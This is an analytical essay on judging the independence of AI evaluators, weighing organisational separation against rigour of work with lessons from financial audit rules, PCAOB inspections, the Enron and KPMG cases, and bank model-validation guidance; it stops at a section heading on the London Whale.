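# Judging the independence of AI evaluators: organisational separation or rigour of challenge

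## Two ways to judge whether an AI evaluator is independent

AI evaluators test an AI system, or check the safety claims of the company that developed it, to learn what the system can do and what harm it could cause. Their work ranges from running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, to red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail or cause harm. Some evaluators also review the developer's internal safety records. Most people who rely on the results cannot repeat the work, so they need another way to decide how far to trust it.

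### Who evaluates AI systems

According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, the leading companies' own staff carry out the main risk assessments, and outsiders confirm or supplement them. Staff have the advantage of seeing nearly everything, but they may go easier on their employer than an outsider would. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US Commerce Department document, raised this risk but acknowledged that internal testing was then the more mature practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that release deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

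Outside the developer there are roughly four kinds of evaluator:

- Commercial contractors, which test for a fee. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, teamed up with the consultancy Accenture in 2026 to build an evaluation practice.
- Non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which published reviews of two parts of an Anthropic risk report in October and November 2026.
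- Government institutes. Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network of them, whose members NAAIMES (2026), its best-practice document, lists.
- Academic groups, which mostly build and run public benchmarks. HELM, from Stanford, is one.

These categories are an imperfect guide to independence. A non-profit can depend on a developer for access to models, and a university group can sell services to the companies it ranks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator in or hires one.

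An evaluator's trustworthiness matters most when it issues a clean report, meaning one that finds no serious problem. If a report describes a flaw, other people can try to reproduce it. A clean report is much harder to check, because the same document could result if the system is sound, if the evaluator missed a flaw, if the evaluator found one and kept quiet, or if the developer removed it from the report. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, compare AI capabilities to a credence good, something whose quality the buyer cannot judge directly. A customer, insurer or regulator who reads a clean report cannot directly judge the quality of either the system or the evaluator.

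### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have faced this problem for much longer, and the standard vocabulary comes from them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule adopted in 2000, treats independence as an objective and unbiased state of mind. An evaluator is independent in fact if its judgement is unbiased, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to doubt that judgement.

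The SEC judges independence in appearance by what a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts would conclude, not by what a suspicious person might think. International accounting ethics rules contain a similar test, and *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), states that independence of mind "is not enough".

An evaluator can be independent by one measure but not the other. An engineer whose husband holds shares in the developer may test its model fairly, but outsiders should not have to take her word for it. An evaluator with no financial stake in the developer may still favour it without noticing. Kalkar and colleagues report a concern that many AI evaluators move in the same social circles as developers' employees and share their schools of thought about which risks matter. A list of shareholdings would not reveal these social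 and intellectual ties.

### The structure test and the substance test

Nobody can inspect an evaluator's state of mind, so a reader has to judge its independence from something visible, either its organisational position or its work.

The structure test judges independence by ownership, funding, appointment, personal ties, and the terms of access and publication. Most of the signs are facts that a contract or a staff list would settle, such as whether the developer pays the evaluator and whether the fee depends on the result. It also matters whether the developer could have shopped around for a friendlier evaluator, and whether a tester can take a job at the developer next month. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and audit roles. On publication, Charnock, Williams and colleagues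 (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, would give the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information before a report comes out, and would leave editorial control with the evaluator. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, also ask whether an evaluator can attack a system hard without risking its future access.

The substance test judges independence by the observed rigour of the work and its effect on decisions. The evidence is how long the evaluator tested, what methods it used, how much effort it put into elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability), what it found, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Bank supervisors have a similar standard, "effective challenge", which requires critical review by objective, informed people who can bring about changes. Judging rigour depends largely on the evaluator's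 records. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before testing starts and to report separately what passed, what failed and what they could not assess. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, calls for enough disclosure that a reader can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, another evaluator can replicate it.

These signs are often missing. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, developers' published accounts frequently left out the methods of outside testing and sometimes the evaluator's name.

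The structure test corresponds closely to independence in appearance. The substance test corresponds more loosely to independence in fact, because rigour takes skill as well as an open mind. An unbiased evaluator who is bad at the job is independent in fact but still fails the substance test, so the test measures something wider than independence. Its results can still be evidence of independence. An evaluator that finds and publishes a flaw that costs the developer money has given fairly strong evidence about its state of mind, while finding nothing gives hardly any evidence.

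### What a clean report is worth

A definition from accounting research helps to separate skill from candour. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". Carried over to AI, for a system that has a serious flaw:

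**chance that the flaw is reported = chance that it is found × chance that it is reported once found**

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of systems have a serious flaw and that evaluators never report a flaw that isn't there. Out of 1,000 systems, 300 are flawed. An evaluator that finds 80% of flaws and reports every one it finds will flag 240 systems. The other 760 get clean reports, but 60 of them are flawed. Someone holding a clean report from this evaluator should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to about 8% (60 in 760).

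Now vary the evaluator, keeping everything else the same:

| Invented evaluator | Finds | Reports, once found | Flawed systems with a clean report | All clean reports | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and candid | 80% | 100% | 60 | 760 | 7.9% |
| Unskilled but candid | 30% | 100% | 210 | 910 | 23.1% |
| Skilled but often silent | 80% | 50% | 180 | 880 | 20.5% |
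| Unskilled and often silent | 30% | 50% | 255 | 955 | 26.7% |

(In general, with a prior chance *p*, a finding rate *f* and a reporting rate *r*, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is *p*(1 − *fr*) / (1 − *pfr*).)

A clean report from the unskilled but fully candid evaluator is worth slightly less than one from the skilled evaluator that withholds half of what it finds. A reader couldn't tell from the reports which weakness was at work. The two rates also reinforce each other, so removing an evaluator's financial conflicts of interest does little to reduce risk if the evaluator can't find much. Making a skilled evaluator candid cuts the remaining risk from 20.5% to 7.9%, while making an unskilled one candid only cuts it from 26.7% to 23.1%.

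Funding and personal ties mainly affect what an evaluator reports, while skill and time mainly affect what it finds. An evaluator worried about its next contract has a reason to soften a finding it has already made. One with three days and no specialists won't make the finding in the first place. Brundage and colleagues note that red-teaming results depend on the testers' skill, and Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints of very short deadlines.

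The two ways of judging independence overlap, because ties can also make an evaluator search less well. The SEC's rule cites research on "self-serving bias", in which a stake in the outcome skews what a person perceives, and testimony that such influences can be "extremely subtle". Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, found that the longer an audit firm had served a company, the later misstatements came to light. They also used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 as a natural experiment. Its clients had to change auditors, and their misstatements surfaced faster than those at comparable companies that had kept their auditors. New auditors seem to have found more, though long-serving auditors may have missed misstatements out of habit as much as loyalty.

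Access terms are the agreed rules on which models, data, staff and records an evaluator may use and for how long. They are part of the structure, since the developer typically sets them and a reader can check them on paper, but they affect how many flaws the evaluator finds. Charnock and colleagues report that most outside evaluations have tested a model through an external interface, which lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs but not see the developer's live internal systems. Suppose that only half of all serious flaws are visible this way, and that a skilled, candid evaluator finds 80% of the visible ones. It then finds 40% of all serious flaws, and its clean report leaves a 20.5% chance of a flaw. The chance is the same for the evaluator that found 80% and suppressed half, so narrow access can do as much damage as suppression even when everyone is honest.

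This is a good reason to adopt Kalkar and colleagues' proposal to count "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a developer cannot get a clean report by withholding what the evaluator needed to see.

Being separate from the developer also doesn't give an evaluator the means to test a model. Adan and colleagues describe a joint exercise in 2025 in which Kenya's government institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no published record of Kenya running a model. It is unknown whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

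### The case for each test

The best argument for the structure test is that anyone can apply it from outside, before the work begins. The SEC reasons that because objectivity can rarely be observed directly, investors have to go by external circumstances. A lawyer who knows nothing about language models can check the contract for who pays and who may redact, and a legislator can turn the same checks into rules. The structure test also covers bias that the evaluator isn't aware of.

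One objection is that evaluators have reputations to protect, which should keep them honest whoever pays. The SEC answered this for auditors by citing studies as evidence that a scandal hurts the whole firm, while the income from a client goes largely to one partner and one office. That answer applies less well to a small non-profit, where the few people who benefit from the income would also bear the disgrace. But such a non-profit may depend on a few developers for access, which a good public reputation doesn't replace.

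The argument for the substance test is that it measures what the user of a report needs. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system wants to know if it has a serious flaw, and in the model above only the product of finding and reporting bears on that. Ownership and funding matter through their effect on that product. People who choose auditors appear to think this way. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that the audit committee members it studied gave more weight to an auditor's past accuracy than to other signs of quality.

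A track record takes years to build, and most readers lack the expertise to judge a technical evaluation. One way to avoid the wait is a planted-flaw test, in which someone hides a known fault in a system to see whether the evaluator finds it.

Rajgopal and colleagues offer a rough comparison of the two kinds of sign. They took alleged audit failings from 141 SEC enforcement cases and 153 class action lawsuits, and checked which of 14 common indicators predicted the six most frequent failings. Restatements, where a company corrects accounts it has already published, performed best, predicting all six. They are a sign of substance, but they arrive after investors have relied on the wrong figures. The share of an auditor's fees that came from auditing, rather than from selling the client other services, predicted five of the six, and a reader can know it much earlier. This seems to favour the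 structure test, although the researchers lean towards reading higher audit fees as a sign of more effort, and most of the allegations were settled without establishing who was right.

### The four combinations

Both tests come in degrees, but treating each as a pass or a fail gives four combinations:

| | Passes the substance test | Fails the substance test |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the structure test** | Separate and rigorous | Separate but shallow |
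| **Fails the structure test** | Tied but rigorous | Tied and shallow |

When the tests of separation and rigour agree, a reader can use whichever is easier to apply. The cases where they disagree are more informative. A separate but shallow evaluator has no stake in the outcome but is unlikely to find flaws, perhaps because it lacks the skill or the time. Its clean reports are dangerous because they look respectable. A tied but rigorous evaluator takes the developer's money, or works in its offices, and still reports serious flaws. Rejecting its work because of these ties would throw away good evidence, but a reader who accepts it is assuming that the evaluator will be just as candid when the next finding is more damaging to the developer.

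The choice between the tests depends heavily on how often tied evaluators are rigorous and how often separate ones are shallow. If tied evaluators are almost never rigorous, screening them out by structure excludes few rigorous evaluators. If separate evaluators are often shallow, a reader can conclude very little about a system from a clean report by an evaluator that passes the structural test.

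## Financial auditors: rules on ties and fees, and inspection of the work

US regulators have checked financial auditors for both separation and rigour for more than twenty years, so auditing is a good place to see how often the two go together. The SEC decides which ties disqualify an auditor from checking a listed company's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up in 2002, inspects samples of the audits. According to Kalkar and colleagues, legislators have started to require audits of AI developers too, and Illinois will require them annually from 2028.

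### The rules on ties

The SEC's independence rule, Rule 2-01, begins with a general standard, which requires independence both in fact and in the eyes of a reasonable investor. Under the text in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, the SEC applies this standard by looking first at whether a relationship or service does any of four things:

- gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest
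- puts the auditor in the position of auditing its own work
- has the auditor acting as the client's manager or employee
- makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

The rule then lists ties that disqualify an auditor outright. The audit firm, the people working on the audit, and their spouses and dependants may not own even one share in the client. Someone who inherits shares has 30 days to get rid of them. The auditor's fee may not depend on what it finds.

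Many of the stricter limits come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. An auditor may not sell its client any of ten kinds of service, including bookkeeping, asset valuation, internal audit, executive recruitment and legal advice. Five of these are allowed if the audit will not cover the results. Other services, including most tax advice, generally need approval from the client's audit committee, a group of directors independent of management. The SEC does not cap what an auditor may earn from permitted services, but partners on the audit may not be paid for selling them.

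The cooling-off rule covers auditors who go to work for a client. If a client hires a member of the audit team for a role such as finance chief, the audit firm loses its independence unless that person had been off the team for a full year before the current audit began. The firm bears the penalty, so it has a reason to track where its staff go.

Partner rotation limits how long one person can run an audit. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit's quality must leave after five years and stay away for another five. Other senior partners on the team must leave after seven years and stay away for two. SEC staff explained in 2003 that part of the aim is a "fresh look" at the client (reproduced in PwC, 2003). They therefore count a partner's years with the client across firms. A partner who has led an audit for three years and then takes the client to a rival firm can lead it for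 only two more.

Small audit firms are exempt from the rotation requirement if the PCAOB reviews each affected audit at least every three years. For these firms, the SEC accepts inspection of the work in place of a limit on ties.

The PCAOB's Rule 3526 also requires an audit firm, before taking on a client, to describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence and discuss the possible effects with the audit committee, as *Communication with Audit Committees About Independence* explains. The firm must repeat this at least once a year, a requirement quoted in Mondaq's *PCAOB Staff Provides Guidance on Audit Committee Communications*. A firm that has broken an independence rule but believes it can continue as auditor must summarise each violation for the committee, according to *Audit Committees* (2019).

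Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, called an auditor's compliance with the listed prohibitions "necessary but not sufficient", because the general independence standard still applies to whatever the list leaves out.

Two large ties remain legal. One is an audit firm's long service to the same company. Congress considered making companies change audit firms but required only the rotation of people, after what Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) describes as heavy lobbying by accountants. TXCPA (2024), the Texas accountants' society, cites a count of 18 companies that had kept the same auditor for at least a century. Singer and Zhang found that misstatements surface later under long-serving auditors, which suggests that long service does some harm.

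The company also still pays the auditor's fee, although since 2002 the audit committee, rather than management, has hired the auditor. Lee and Crenshaw, two SEC commissioners, quote the law professor Lynn Stout as saying that people who get to choose their own watchdog are "not going to choose the toughest animal around".

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company, from the mid-1980s until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997, which cut its reported profit by almost $600 million. Much of the misstatement came from partnerships that had kept debts and losses out of Enron's accounts.

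Andersen had several ties to Enron, and present rules would have caught only some of them:

| Tie | Present rule | Would Andersen have broken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen took over much of Enron's internal audit work in the 1990s | Ban on selling internal audit to an audit client | Yes |
| Andersen advised on the partnerships and then audited the results | General standard, and the principle against auditing one's own work | Probably, though accounting advice is not itself a banned service |
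| Other services brought in more than the audit | No limit on amount; the audit committee must approve each service | Not because of the amount |
| David Duncan led the audit from 1997 | Five-year limit for the lead partner | No, but 2001 would have been his last year |
| Enron's chief accounting officer had worked for Andersen | One-year cooling-off period | No, he had left Andersen in 1991 |
| Enron paid its auditor | None | No |

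According to the Powers report (2002), which a committee of Enron's directors wrote after the collapse, Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of Enron's partnerships, on top of its regular audit fee.

Judging auditors' independence by their fees would not have singled out Enron. In 2000, large American companies commonly paid their auditors more for other work than for the audit, so an investor who avoided every company with Enron's mix of fees would have avoided much of the stock market.

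Andersen's own files contained better warnings. In 1997 its auditors proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's reported profit of $105 million by $51 million. Enron declined, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway, saying the amount was immaterial. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's specialists on accounting rules, later objected to how Enron was accounting for some of its partnerships. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Andersen took Bass off Enron matters the next month, after Enron complained.

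So Andersen had the skill to find at least some of the problems, but it neither made the client correct them nor told investors. Its ties to clients are an obvious explanation. But outsiders could not see these episodes at the time, and the profession's own check on rigour, in which audit firms reviewed one another, did not reveal them. Around the end of 2001, Deloitte finished a review of Andersen's quality controls and gave it a clean report. Congress then replaced peer review of listed-company auditors with PCAOB inspections.

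### Do fees predict the quality of an audit?

One bad audit by a firm that earned large consulting fees is not enough to show that the fees were the cause. In February 2001 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors, which let researchers compare thousands of companies.

*The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first fee disclosures, from just over 3,000 companies, to look for signs that managers had manipulated their reported profits. The signs included profits that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts, and unusually large discretionary accruals. Accruals are entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash. Researchers estimate the normal amount from figures such as a company's sales and equipment, and treat the remainder, called discretionary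 accruals, as a possible sign of manipulation.

Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more of both signs, while companies that paid more for the audit itself showed less. Share prices fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees, which suggests investors saw a problem.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) reached a different answer in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They studied auditors' own decisions on whether to issue a going-concern opinion, which warns that the client may not survive the next year. Clients dislike these warnings, so an auditor protecting its income has a reason not to issue them. Among 1,158 companies in financial distress, 96 received a first warning. After allowing for each company's condition, they found no significant link between non-audit fees and the chance of a warning.

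These results can both be right. If a distressed client fails without a warning, investors will sue, so the auditor has a strong reason to be candid whatever it earns from consulting. Accruals involve many small judgements that nobody is likely to look at again, so an auditor can give way on them at little risk. But accruals are a noisy measure, and a fast-growing company may have unusual accruals and also need a lot of consulting. The going-concern study has the cleaner measure, but 96 warnings may be too few to detect a modest effect.

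Later work mostly weakened the case against non-audit fees. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, repeated the first study's tests with accruals adjusted for company performance. They found no systematic evidence that the fees compromised auditors.

In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) examined whether companies that bought particular non-audit services from their auditors restated their accounts more often. They found no significant link for internal audit or the design of financial computer systems, both of which Congress had just banned. Companies that bought tax services, which Congress still allowed, had fewer restatements. Only those that bought miscellaneous "unspecified" services had more. In *A Review of Archival Auditing Research*, DeFond and Zhang (2014) found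 little evidence that non-audit services make audits worse, but more evidence that they make investors doubt auditors.

There are at least two reasons not to dismiss fees altogether. First, the fee mix predicted alleged audit failings well in Rajgopal and colleagues' comparison. Second, current fees may be the wrong measure. *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Causholli, Chambers and Payne, 2014) found signs that, before the 2002 reforms, audits were weaker at clients that later bought more services from their auditor. This is consistent with the Enron case, where Andersen partners were thinking about $100 million a year when Enron was paying about half that.

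On balance, the amount of consulting an auditor sells to its client is a weak indicator of audit quality. The bans on selling it are better justified as a way to protect the appearance of independence.

### Bias that the auditor does not notice

Donald Cook (1950), then an SEC commissioner, warned that the most dangerous influences on an accountant are those "the accountant himself does not recognize". Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006) developed the idea in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, arguing that auditors seldom decide to sell their opinion. In the process they call "moral seduction", an auditor who wants to keep a client reads ambiguous evidence in the client's favour, accepts a small stretch of the rules, and then has to defend it the next year, when the stretch is larger.

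The paper also offers an explanation for why reform does not go further. A scandal draws public attention, but the attention fades while the accounting firms, which have a great deal at stake, keep lobbying. What happened to mandatory firm rotation fits this explanation fairly well.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes two experiments on unconscious bias. In one, students read identical information about the possible sale of a fictional company. Each played the buyer, the seller, the buyer's auditor or the seller's auditor. At the end, the researchers asked the auditors for their private estimate of the company's true value, and offered to pay them more the closer they came to impartial experts' valuation. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. Slanting this estimate could only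 lose them money, so the role had apparently changed what they believed.

In the other experiment, 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and the rest imagined that a different company doing business with it had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to decide that its accounts followed the rules.

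Neither experiment reproduces a real audit, where colleagues review the file and a mistake can end a career. Those pressures may well reduce the bias. But the bias appeared even though the imaginary clients paid nothing and had no history with the auditor.

The fee studies compare auditors who earn a lot from consulting with auditors who earn a little, but in both groups the client pays for the audit. If that basic relationship causes most of the bias, both groups will have it, and the comparison will show almost no difference. The studies could therefore find that consulting fees do little harm even if the audit fee does a lot. Separating the two effects requires changing who appoints and pays the auditor, as researchers later did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

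Disclosure also has limits. Under Rule 3526 an audit committee learns about an auditor's relationships, but an auditor that mistakenly believes it is objective will affirm this in writing without lying.

### How the PCAOB inspects audits

In a PCAOB inspection, an outside body applies a substance test to finished work. Every year the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. In 2024 its inspectors visited 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

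Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. In 2024 these included audits of regional banks, companies going through mergers, and technology companies with complicated revenue. They pick others at random to keep the selection unpredictable. The audit firm has no say in the choice.

The inspectors concentrate on a few difficult areas of each audit, where they read the auditor's working papers and question the team. If they still suspect a problem after discussing it, they describe it in writing and the firm can reply. The firm also sees a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to contest it.

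The PCAOB publishes its inspection findings in three parts of a report. Part I.A covers audits in which the firm signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. Part I.B covers other breaches of PCAOB standards, and Part I.C covers possible breaches of the independence rules. Criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls stay private unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. The PCAOB (2026) released two sets of these criticisms in September.

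The headline "deficiency rate" is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these figures for the six largest US firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Those four together (the "Big Four")** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
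| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

All six firms work under the same independence rules, but in 2023 inspectors found inadequate evidence in 25 of the 29 BDO audits they reviewed, compared with 10 of 57 at PwC. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It was higher at smaller American firms outside the global networks, including 52% in 2024 at those large enough for a yearly inspection. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), 66% of brokerage audits, which the PCAOB inspects separately, had faults in 2025.

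An auditor can therefore meet detailed rules on ties and fees and still do inadequate work. This happens often, though the rates found in inspections overstate how common it is, because inspectors seek out risky audits.

A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte, where 3 of 64 inspected audits were deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit industry's own association, adds that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025 led to a restatement. This is less reassuring about the audits than about the accounts, because an auditor can do very little and still give the right opinion if the company's figures are sound. Inspectors assess how likely the auditor was to notice if something had been wrong.

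### Why the deficiency rate fell

The Big Four's 8% rate for 2025 is the lowest in figures going back to 2020, when it was 12%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. PCAOB staff had earlier attributed part of the 2024 improvement to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision.

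George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical of the Big Four's inspection results. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the rate would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued, and puts the odds that the fall in the Big Four's rate was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. This suggests that either the audits or the inspections changed.

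Kramer suspects the inspections. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. The board or the SEC can also remove findings that a firm contests, in a secret process. One clue is that all four reports for 2024 had the same date, while the dates of those for 2025 spanned nine weeks, with EY's last. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, which had the steepest fall, and neither body has said whether they stood aside from decisions about it. Kramer admits that this is speculation.

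Other evidence is mixed. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its penalties halved to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). This suggests a softer regulator, though enforcement is separate from inspection. Regulators in other countries saw no comparable improvement. In an international survey, 35% of inspected listed-company audits had at least one finding in 2025, up from 26% in 2022 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*), but the comparison is loose because national regulators count findings differently. In their own account, published in October, PCAOB staff said the improvement was continuing across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026).

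It is too early to say who is right. The fall from 26% to 20% came under the previous board, which had no obvious wish to flatter the firms, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. But using the 8% as evidence about auditors means trusting the inspectors, so the inspectors' ties matter too, including who appoints them, who can overrule them and where they used to work.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

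An audit firm can also cheat on the inspection, as KPMG did. The PCAOB had found deficiencies in more than half of the KPMG audits it inspected in 2014, and the firm's leaders were under pressure to improve. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB inspector, who brought confidential documents with him. According to the SEC's 2019 order against the firm, senior colleagues soon asked him which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, and he told them.

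KPMG later obtained the lists for 2016 and 2017 too. A PCAOB employee who was hoping for a job at KPMG passed them to another former inspector already working there.

The 2016 list was especially useful because of its timing. Auditors then had 45 days after signing a report to finish assembling their files, and the PCAOB normally named its choices only shortly before an inspection. Having the list early, KPMG partners could arrange extra reviews of the chosen audits, many of which were of banks, and improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. Investors had already received the audit opinions by then. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner who had heard about the latest list reported it inside the firm. KPMG dismissed those involved, told the regulators, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

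The same SEC order also describes how KPMG auditors cheated on internal training exams by sharing answers, including on exams that the SEC had required after an earlier case. Some also lowered the pass mark and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right.

An inspection is evidence about a firm's other audits only if the firm treats the inspected ones like the rest. Once KPMG knew which audits would be inspected, a good result might just mean that it had worked harder on those. The leak depended on a familiar kind of tie, between inspectors and a firm that might hire them. Choosing some audits at random makes the sample harder to guess, but does not stop an inspector from handing over the list.

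## Bank model validation: the requirement of effective challenge

Audit regulators disqualify auditors who have certain ties to the companies they audit, however good their work. US bank supervisors are less strict about ties when it comes to checking a bank's mathematical models. They let the bank's own employees do it, and judge them mainly by whether they do it well. The supervisors' term for doing it well is "effective challenge".

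### What bank models are for

A bank model is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the value of a security that rarely trades or the amount the bank could lose on its investments in a day. Large banks also use models to work out how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. A model that understates risk can therefore let a bank hold less capital, which saves it money until losses occur.

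In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. According to the guidance, banks were applying models to more complex products and a wider range of decisions, partly because of new capital rules. Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, or checking that a model performs as intended. SR 11-7 also covered how banks build, use and govern models.

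Bank regulators were worried that a model could contain errors, or that a bank could use a sound model for something it was not designed to do. To catch both problems, a reviewer has to understand the business as well as the mathematics.

### The three conditions

The Federal Reserve and OCC defined effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence, and described evidence for each:

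| Condition | What it requires | What an examiner can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Reviewers have no stake in whether the model passes | They did not build the model and will not use it; their pay and appraisals reflect the quality of their reviews; the bank's culture encourages questions |
| Competence | Reviewers understand the model and its purpose | Technical skill; knowledge of the business line; testing of their own, rather than reliance on the developer's word |
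| Influence | Their objections lead to changes | Explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate problems; a senior manager behind them; past cases where the bank changed or restricted a model because of a review |

Influence adds a third factor to the formula for audit quality:

**chance that the flaw is fixed = chance that it is found × chance that it is reported once found × chance that the bank acts on the report**

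If reviewers find and report 80% of flaws but managers act on only half the reports, the bank fixes 40% of its flaws. It would fix just as many if reviewers found half as many flaws and managers acted on every report.

The supervisors welcomed challenges from the people who use a model, but warned that users tend not to question results that help them. A trader is far more likely to complain that a model overstates the risk of a trade than that it understates it.

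### Why a bank's own staff may validate its models

Under the 2011 guidance, validators should generally be people who neither developed the model nor use it, though they can work for the same bank. Developers and users may do some of the validation themselves, provided that an independent person critically reviews their work and carries out further checks.

The supervisors wrote that independence is a way to get the incentives right, "not an end in itself". Separate reporting lines may support independence, but it "should be judged by actions and outcomes". They suggested looking at how thorough the documentation is, what problems objective reviewers identified, and what managers did about them.

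The requirement of effective challenge is almost entirely a test of the quality of the validation work, with organisational separation as one of several things that make good work more likely. There is also a practical case for using insiders, because outsiders would struggle to learn the purpose and data of each model. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told Senate investigators that the bank had hundreds of models for just one measure of risk.

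### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. The supervisors expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* retains effective challenge. Effective challenge now requires expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. The supervisors have also moved further from judging validation by organisational structure, writing that its quality depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review" rather than on how the bank organises its risk management.

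But they have also removed much of the detail that helped an examiner judge rigour, including the advice to tie reviewers' pay to the quality of their work and the suggestion to look for past cases where a review changed a model. The new guidance still describes documentation as a way to track recommendations and responses. It also accepts that an "urgent business need" may justify using a model before validation is complete, if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on its use.

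The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Its principles apply to other AI models. Each bank has to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems under its general risk management. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reported in April that the supervisors planned to request information about banks' AI models, including these two kinds.

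### The London Whale

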